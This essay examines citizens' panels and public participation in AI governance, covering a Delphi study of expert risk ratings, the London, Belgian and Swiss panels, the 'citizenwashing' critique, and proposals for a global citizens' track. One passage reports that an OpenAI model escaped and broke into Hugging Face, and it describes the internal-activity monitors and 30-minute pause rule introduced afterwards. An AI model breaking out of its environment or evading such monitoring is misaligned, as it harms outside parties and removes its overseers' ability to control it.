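If the frameworks simply reflected expert opinion, experts would rank dangerous capabilities far above social harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate AI risks. They used three rounds of the Delphi method between September and November 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, saw each other's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their answers. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which is not an AI developer, funded the study.

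The experts considered 24 areas of risk. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

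With no new measures, 18 of the 24 areas had at least a 10 per cent average chance of a catastrophe within five years. Sensible precautions reduced every risk, but five areas stayed above 10 per cent:

| Area of risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with pragmatic measures | Tracked in the laboratories' frameworks? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | Yes |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | Yes |
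| Environmental harm | 12% | No |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | No |
| Concentrated power | 11% | Only in part |

The Belgian panel addressed all of the last three subjects in its own messages. When the experts each named their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27 per cent, and concentrated power second, with 24 per cent. So neither the citizens nor these experts drew the boundary where the frameworks do. Dependence on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only 20th for severity, so experts too can worry about things they do not expect to be catastrophic.

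The percentages warrant caution because one category covers both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, and the loss is far more likely. The 12 per cent for environmental harm may largely reflect costs, and the 12 per cent for weapons may reflect deaths. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

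In the experts' ratings, all 24 areas had at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with precautions, including exposure to toxic content. That looks suspiciously uniform, perhaps because people who have to divide 100 points among five boxes put a few in each out of habit. The experts also rated only their own fields, which may worry them more than they worry other people, and some had nominated themselves for the study. The order of the risks is more credible than the numbers, though small differences in rank mean little. The breadth of the list is the most credible of the three.

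The experts in the study also judged users and the wider public most vulnerable to AI risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for addressing them to developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues compare this with aviation, where passengers face the danger and engineers and regulators must prevent it. But aviation has mandatory standards and liability that give the responsible parties a reason to act, while such rules for AI are new or missing. This supports the panels' demand for a say, since the people most exposed currently have few ways to protect themselves.

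### Why the lists differ

Part of the gap comes from the groups' different tasks. The Belgian members discussed Europe's future over five years and the Swiss wrote proposals for their own society and politicians, while the companies asked which capabilities of a single model could lead to severe harm. When people are asked directly about extreme risks, as in the Quinnipiac and Swiss surveys, many say they are worried. But the difference in tasks cannot explain the whole gap, because the London and Swiss members could raise any subject and neither group made a formal recommendation about AI that escapes human control.

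Survey evidence counts against another possible explanation, that lay people cannot judge rare and extreme events and so fall back on what they know. The 2024 survey *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* had 400 American voters and 120 AI experts rate the likelihood and the impact of 18 scenarios separately. If lay people overlooked extreme events, the voters should have rated them lower than the experts did. Instead, the voters rated existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, as more likely than the experts did. They also rated misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons, as more likely and more damaging.

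Like the experts, the voters considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones but far more harmful if they happened. This shows that ordinary people can separate how likely a disaster is from how bad it would be, rather than simply giving everything a high score. But the survey does not establish whether the voters were too alarmed or the experts too relaxed. The experts were also a small and perhaps unusual group, since the researchers had emailed 8,000 to find 120.

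A more convincing explanation is that panels judge what is acceptable, while laboratories judge what their models can do. A company can test whether a model helps a student to make a pathogen, but it cannot run a similar test for unemployment, which depends on thousands of employers, or for concentrated power, which depends on a whole market. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, adds that guardrails on models may do little about such problems, which may also need competition policy and labour protections. This is a good reason for the frameworks to leave jobs out, but not for the governments at Bletchley to do so, since they can write labour law.

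The laboratories also judge which risks are acceptable. The "risk acceptance" section of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, if it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. In the framework, the company acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis and says that measures should balance safety with innovation. Anthropic's reports explain whether the company believes a model's benefits justify its risks. Citizens' panels exist to make such judgements, but the companies make them on everyone's behalf, mostly without consulting outsiders.

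The public's priorities differ from those of summits and laboratories mostly because the groups have different tasks. Lay people's supposed inability to see extreme risks explains very little of the difference. Neither factor explains why companies decide on their own how much risk the public should bear.

### Can a panel judge risks it cannot measure?

Panel members can ask experts what AI can do, which is a fairly easy answer to Eric Schmidt's claim that outsiders cannot understand it. A more careful critic could still have doubts. People learn about most dangers from experience, and nobody has experience of an AI system that sabotages its successors. Some of the evidence is too dangerous to show to forty members of the public, and the rest goes out of date quickly. Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

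People cannot easily say whether a risk is acceptable without knowing how large it is. The experts in the Delphi study disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially from dangerous capabilities and misalignment, which have no history to learn from. If one witness tells a panel that the chance is negligible and the next says it is one in five, the members have little basis for judging the risk and may recommend measures they can picture, such as labels and training courses. A government could cite that advice, which carries democratic authority, to move money away from work on the least likely and worst outcomes.

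The best reply is to divide the work, so that assemblies set values and limits and later review conduct, while specialists handle technical diagnosis and emergencies. The French citizens' convention on climate, which met in 2019 and 2020, worked partly this way. Its 150 members had to propose how to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice, but did not have to calculate how fast the planet was warming.

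Disagreement among experts makes this harder but not impossible, because members can give conditional answers. A 12 per cent chance over five years, spread evenly, is about 2.5 per cent a year, or one in 40. An assembly could say whether it would accept a yearly chance of one in 40, one in 1,000 or one in a million, and which benefits would change its mind. Specialists would then estimate the yearly chance for a given model. In case they could not agree, the assembly could also say in advance whether the burden of proof falls on the company that wants to release the model or the critic who wants to stop it. The same issue lay behind the "gates" that participants discussed at Bletchley, and it involves values as much as engineering.

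OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows what such a division could look like. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company introduced new monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity with every fragment of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitored work uses roughly 20 per cent more computing power as a result.

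Members of a citizens' panel could reasonably ask why staff get 30 minutes to respond to an alert instead of five, whether more monitoring would be worth another 20 per cent, and who outside the company should hear about an alert. No panel could design those detectors or respond to an alert within 30 minutes, but its members could check a year later whether staff had paused when they should have.

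Specialists can also be badly wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was running this monitoring on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. There is no reason to think a panel would have foreseen the breach, but a company that can underestimate its own models should not be the only judge of its conduct.

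A practical weakness of the reply is that a panel can review only what it is allowed to see. A company that keeps the logs, chooses the examples and redacts the reports can make careless conduct look careful. Review by citizens would therefore need independent investigators with access to the records. It would also need organisers who put catastrophic risks on the agenda, since the Swiss case shows that a widely shared fear can drop out when members choose the subjects themselves. Of the three panels, London's has come closest so far to setting such limits, but its members' list of red lines dealt with inequality, personal data and the courts rather than catastrophe.

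## What governments and summits did with the results

The panels in London, Belgium and Switzerland could only advise, so their effect depended on decision-makers. Conveners use the word "influence" for several different results. Decision-makers may read a panel's report or meet its members, or they may state publicly which recommendations they accept or reject, and why. A panel changes a decision only if a government does something it would not otherwise have done.

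An attendance list shows that officials heard a panel, and a published reply shows that they answered it. OpenAI, for example, answered the 2023 ranking in two paragraphs but announced no change. To show that a panel changed a decision, a researcher must know what the government planned beforehand, find signs that officials used the panel's work, and rule out the influence of other groups that wanted the same thing. South Korea's panel on nuclear reactors is an easy case because the government asked one question and followed the answer. Most proposals about AI are harder to trace because they are so broad that some later policy is bound to resemble them.

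The London panel's first recommendation was a global body of citizens, impartial experts and governments. The UN General Assembly has since created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the United Nations promises every country "a seat at the table". Governments had their own reasons for setting up these bodies, and there is no known link to the London panel's 11 members. Neither body has a place for randomly chosen citizens, the most unusual part of the recommendation.

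### The London panel after the summit

Many people heard from the London panel, but few of them were in government. Most members agreed to stay involved. In December 2023 Janet Wiegold and another member, Sharif, opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit by presenting the recommendations. In January Wiegold spoke at a school's regional conference on AI in education, and several members joined a workshop on technology in schools, according to Connected by Data. At the panel's own presentation in November, Davies had asked the audience which recommendations they would commit to championing, and he planned to share the replies with the members. Publishing the replies with names would have let outsiders check a year later who had kept their commitments.

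The British government does not appear to have published a reply to the seven recommendations. In March 2024, Connected by Data said one of the next challenges was to make sure policymakers took the recommendations seriously.

The closest thing to a reply is a minister's letter of August 2025, which Davies (2025) reproduces in *Response to Open Letter on Prioritising AI Literacy for All Citizens*. It answered a different document, an open letter, coordinated by Connected by Data, from 70 academics, campaigners and community members who wanted the government to pay for AI education for everyone. Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, replied that the department supported efforts to "embed public voices into AI development", and passed a request for a meeting to officials. By the time Davies published the letter, Clark had left the post and a reshuffle threatened to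 delay the meeting.

Clark's letter also mentioned £187 million for digital skills and AI education. The London panel had asked for public education and training two years earlier, but the letter does not mention the panel, and a government that hopes AI will bring growth would want to pay for skills anyway.

Officials did consult a later group. Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* describes an advisory panel of six people who had taken part in earlier public exercises on AI. Three of them share first names with members of the London panel, so some are probably the same people. In November 2024, officials from the technology department showed the panel early designs for a new digital centre of government and asked for their views. The officials could still change the designs, but Connected by Data does not record whether they did.

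The organisation's strongest claim of influence concerns a six-week school project that the Department for Education commissioned in 2025. Teachers used a toolkit to run classroom discussions about generative AI with more than 1,000 pupils, who stressed the importance of keeping their relationships with teachers. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, writes that the project led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. The pupils were not chosen by lottery, so they were not a mini-public. The claim comes from the group that ran the project, though anyone could test it by comparing the standards before and after. It is plausible because the department had asked for the pupils' views on a subject it was already regulating.

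### Switzerland and Colorado

It is unclear whether any Swiss authority has formally responded to the citizens' assembly, whose proposals came out in February 2026. Less than a year has passed, so it is too early to expect much legislation. Several proposals, such as the federal office for AI and the tax on job losses, would be easy to notice if the government adopted them.

The Swiss foreign ministry's democracy section helped to hold an online workshop on public participation at the international level, described in Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). Switzerland will also host the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027, which would be a natural occasion for the government to respond to its citizens' proposals.

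Colorado's legislature narrowed its AI law within months of Stanford's deliberative poll on it. Lawmakers may have ignored the participants, agreed with them or never heard of the poll. Without public results for each proposal, readers cannot tell whether the changes moved the law in the direction participants wanted. Evidence of influence would have to come from Colorado, such as a legislator citing the poll in a hearing or changing an amendment because of it.

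### Belgium and the charge of "citizenwashing"

The Belgian panel was better placed than the others to influence policy. Its convener held the presidency of the Council of the EU, and the organisers hoped the results would inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which leaders adopted two months after the last session. A foreign ministry official promised to pass the members' work to politicians. The organisers also called it a message to society, "not just political players". EU leaders already wanted more investment in technology, so a call for it in both the panel's results and the agenda would be weak evidence that the panel had influenced them.

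Petit and Oleart (2026) are more critical. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, a peer-reviewed study in *Politics and Governance*, they conclude that the panel helped build support for policies that already suited large technology companies. They call this "citizenwashing", which means creating the illusion of acting for citizens without seriously considering what they say.

The study compares the Belgian panel with a 2023 European Commission panel in which 150 people from across the EU discussed virtual worlds. Petit and Oleart attended all three sessions of both panels and took notes in the plenaries and small groups. In Belgium they could follow only the French-speaking groups, although many sessions were plenaries with interpretation. They also talked to organisers, facilitators and members, sorted the recommendations by theme and listed the experts by employer. They then examined how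 organisers framed the subject and ran the discussions, and what the panels produced.

The Commission asked its panel on virtual worlds what should guide the development of "desirable and fair" ones, which left members little room to ask whether Europe needed them. A Renault manager spoke as an expert, and organisers played a promotional video from the company without a critical response. At one point a comedy troupe improvised answers to the members' questions alongside the experts' real ones. Of the 23 final recommendations, only one mentioned penalties for companies and only one mentioned binding legislation. Three months later the Commission published its own strategy, which drew on the recommendations mainly where they supported its arguments. This selective use is the study's best evidence that an authority used the members' credibility to support its own position.

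Most of the Belgian panel's more than 40 experts came from research, consulting and business. Trade unions and digital rights groups were absent. The organisers' reading list included books by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division, as well as science fiction such as *Black Mirror*. One member pointed out that speakers on defence kept mentioning Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. A moderator cut in and moved on, though the expert briefly addressed the point later.

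Most damagingly, organisers told Petit and Oleart that they had changed the choice of speakers for the last weekend to restore the balance, because members had been very critical of AI in the early sessions. Yet no earlier speaker had attacked AI directly. Organisers should balance the evidence members hear rather than correct their opinions, which means deciding in advance what a reasonable group would think. The change also makes it harder to treat the members' more favourable view of AI at the end as the product of free discussion.

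The study is less convincing about the results. Petit and Oleart write that the economic proposals mainly called for private investment, low taxes and partnerships with business, and that members paid little attention to social and environmental effects. They overlook several of the panel's messages, including the possible robot tax, the environmental penalties and the warning about corporate power. The organisers narrowed the discussion, but the members seem to have partly avoided those limits.

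It is also hard to know what result would have cleared the panel of the charge of citizenwashing. Petit and Oleart accept that citizens may agree with existing policy for good reasons. They object that industry lobbying had already shaped the policy, so agreement looks like capture. But if the members had rejected the policy and the EU had kept it anyway, critics could have called that citizenwashing too. A fairer test would be whether the authority gave a reason or changed the policy when the members disagreed with it.

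The firms that run panels have their own interests. Missions Publiques, a French consultancy, organised both panels for the authorities and had lobbied the Commission to hold one on technology. A company that depends on governments for repeat business has a reason not to embarrass them. Public funding for the field is also growing. Between 2023 and 2025, the EU's research programme gave more than €25 million to at least nine projects on deliberative democracy.

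### How the conveners reply

Connected by Data believes that a panel reviewing a summit, like London's, gives policymakers perspectives they would otherwise miss, at a small share of the event's total cost, though it may not turn the public into decision-makers. It also suspects that officials avoid deliberation because it gives the public more power than a survey does.

Other conveners accept part of the criticism. In *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, Davies and Colom (2025) call for a move from "performative consultations to shared decision-making". They think industry could help pay for public input, but warn that companies could co-opt it.

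The charge fits some panels much better than others. A panel can lend legitimacy only if somebody in power cites it, and the British government never claimed the London panel's support for the summit. Ministers largely ignored the panel, which is a different failure. The danger is greatest when the authority that will make the decision also convenes the panel and picks its speakers, but members also have the best chance of affecting the decision under that arrangement.

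Giving panels binding power would answer the complaint that they are tokens, but it would strengthen the objection that everyone else is asked to defer blindly to the few people drawn by lot. Petit and Oleart quote the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who regards mini-publics as a "shortcut" for this reason and writes, "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." Petit and Oleart still see a role for deliberation, but they want it to involve the unions, parties and campaign groups that can carry an argument into wider politics.

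In 2015 Taiwan's government consulted the public online about how to regulate Uber and brought in the taxi unions. It put recommendations from both into its policy, according to a columnist in City AM. The taxi drivers had the most to lose, and their unions could press the government afterwards, whereas members of a citizens' panel usually disperse when it ends.

### What place later summits gave the public

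An open public consultation, with the usual limits of that format, preceded the Paris summit of February 2025. A coalition for inclusive AI that began at the summit plans to hold deliberative polls in more than 100 countries. If the polls succeed, they could produce far better evidence of global opinion than any summit has had.

In New Delhi in February 2026, the main event on public participation was the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium, a meeting of researchers and organisers held alongside the summit. Some of the work presented there showed the limits of consulting people only online, and the need for community organisations that can reach people who would never join a formal process. According to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*, discussions at the symposium led to a new coalition that wants a permanent place for citizens in global meetings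 on AI.

The coalition's first target was the UN's Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva in July 2026. Davies's submission to the organisers asked for exhibition space for the results of earlier panels, and for places on the speaking list for people who had represented those panels. It also proposed letting citizens taking part in discussions elsewhere question the delegates by video, an idea that came from the London panel's session with experts.

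The coalition launched its plans at a breakfast meeting that was an official side event. *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) also records a workshop for practitioners, funders and campaigners at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. During the same week, the coalition had a stand at a large AI exhibition in the city. These events gave supporters of public participation a much better platform than they had at Bletchley, but one still at the edge of the programme.

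Even organised groups found it hard to reach governments. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions jointly complained that governments and other participants had limited opportunities to talk directly. They also found that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented. They asked for help with visas, especially for participants from the global South, and for at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. Members of the public chosen by lottery would probably have found it even harder to reach ministers.

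### Proposals for a permanent place

In 2024 Connected by Data set out five templates for involving citizens worldwide in decisions about AI. They include online tools for gathering opinions, local discussions that feed into a global process, a citizens' review of an international meeting, and citizen "rapporteurs" who sit in on official talks and report back. The templates differ a great deal in what they require of a host government, which must admit rapporteurs to its talks but can read the results of an online exercise at any time.

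The Citizens' Track, which the coalition launched in July 2026, would combine several of these methods. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises a white paper that four researchers and campaigners wrote for the track. Communities around the world would hold their own assemblies alongside a transnational one. The results would enter official meetings at agreed moments, called "docking points", when governments must make room for them. These could be a chance to comment before officials settle the agenda, or a slot in the main programme.

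Davies also wants somebody to track how public input affected the discussions and to tell participants what happened. People affected by AI would help check whether governments had kept their promises. These additions matter more than the docking points, because a slot on the agenda ensures that delegates hear the public, but they could still ignore what they hear. On the scale that Ovadya and colleagues use, such a system would probably remain at level 1, because governments could interpret the results as they wished.

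Davies presents a climate assembly as a model for connecting citizens to global decisions. At the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil, organisers launched a citizens' track connected to an assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery. The members spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject and then made recommendations. The assembly is good evidence that people from many countries can deliberate together in different languages, but Davies does not name a decision at the conference that it changed.

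The PAVE Case Book, a collection of examples, supports the proposal. It covers more than 80 processes from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). The average is about 2,500 people per process, far more than any citizens' panel could seat, so much of the total must come from large exercises in which each person contributed far less time. The case book shows that public participation on AI is common, but participant numbers don't measure how often it changed anything.

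The immediate problem is money. The University of Sheffield, the Swiss foreign ministry and two other bodies provided seed funding, and much of the rest of the work was unpaid. A few weeks after the launch, Connected by Data reported that the next steps had no dedicated budget. It hoped for hundreds of community assemblies before the next Global Dialogue in 2027, and was designing a small unit to support them. Even with the money, someone would have to combine the views of hundreds of groups that recruited participants in different ways and read different materials.

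Landemore would start with the AI companies instead, for the sake of speed. ChatGPT and Meta AI each reach about a billion people a month, and Gemini more than 900 million. She wants the companies to use their chatbots to ask people what AI should do for them, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. Her plan has three tiers:

1. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a short draft charter, with separate results for each region so that real disagreements remain visible.
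2. People would then discuss and correct the draft together online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Countries would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A final global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, could approve, amend or replace the earlier text.

The charter would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She suggests that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. That would give the charter some force, but the countries and companies that control the chips would have to agree.

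She admits that the people who answered in the first tier might not represent humanity, which would limit the draft's legitimacy. She responds that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion. The comparison is poor because women in many countries waited more than a century for the vote, while her plan's main argument is that time is short. The first tier would also exclude many people, since 2.2 billion are still offline, according to the Global Network Initiative.

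The models could distort the answers as well. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or individualist than any society surveyed, and the models tended to reflect a narrower range of moral views than people hold worldwide. If such models summarised everybody's views, the "global" charter might reflect one narrow culture. It would also be hard to see how they had turned millions of answers into a text. Having several models debate the draft would leave a record of their disagreements, but Landemore acknowledges that a few companies would still control them all.

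| | Citizens' Track | Landemore's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | Community assemblies | AI companies' chatbots |
| First result | Evidence for the 2027 Global Dialogue | A draft charter within months |
| Link to governments | Docking points at official meetings | Later assemblies, referendums and the UN |
| Main difficulty | Little money, and no duty to act on the results | Companies run the first stage |

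The first tier of Landemore's plan would do badly on the tests of independence, because developers would pay for it and run the tools that interpret the answers. Her later tiers are meant to correct this. But people who receive a finished draft tend to edit it instead of starting again, so the companies' version could survive mostly intact. An outside body could reduce this risk by writing the questions and publishing the anonymised answers, so other researchers could write rival drafts. Her questions are at least broader than those in the companies' own forums, because people could reply that AI should not do certain things at all.

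### Ireland's unanswered call

In Ireland, a joint committee of both houses of parliament recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report, as one of 85 recommendations, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee repeated the call in its second report, on 9 June 2026. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, who argues that earlier assemblies built momentum for action on difficult social questions. Geoghegan also cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect up to 40 per cent of Irish jobs.

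The second call suggests that the government had not set up an assembly by then, and it is unclear whether the government has agreed to one since. Geoghegan belongs to one of the governing parties, so the idea has support on the government's side. Ireland also has a good record of acting on such advice. In 2018, it held a referendum on abortion after a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution.

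How much an Irish assembly on AI achieves could depend on its timing. The committee also wanted a National AI Office by August 2026 to lead an immediate, government-wide approach. If that office settles the main policies before the assembly meets, its members will be commenting on a finished plan. The government could avoid this by naming a few decisions it will leave open until the assembly reports and promising to answer each recommendation by a fixed date.
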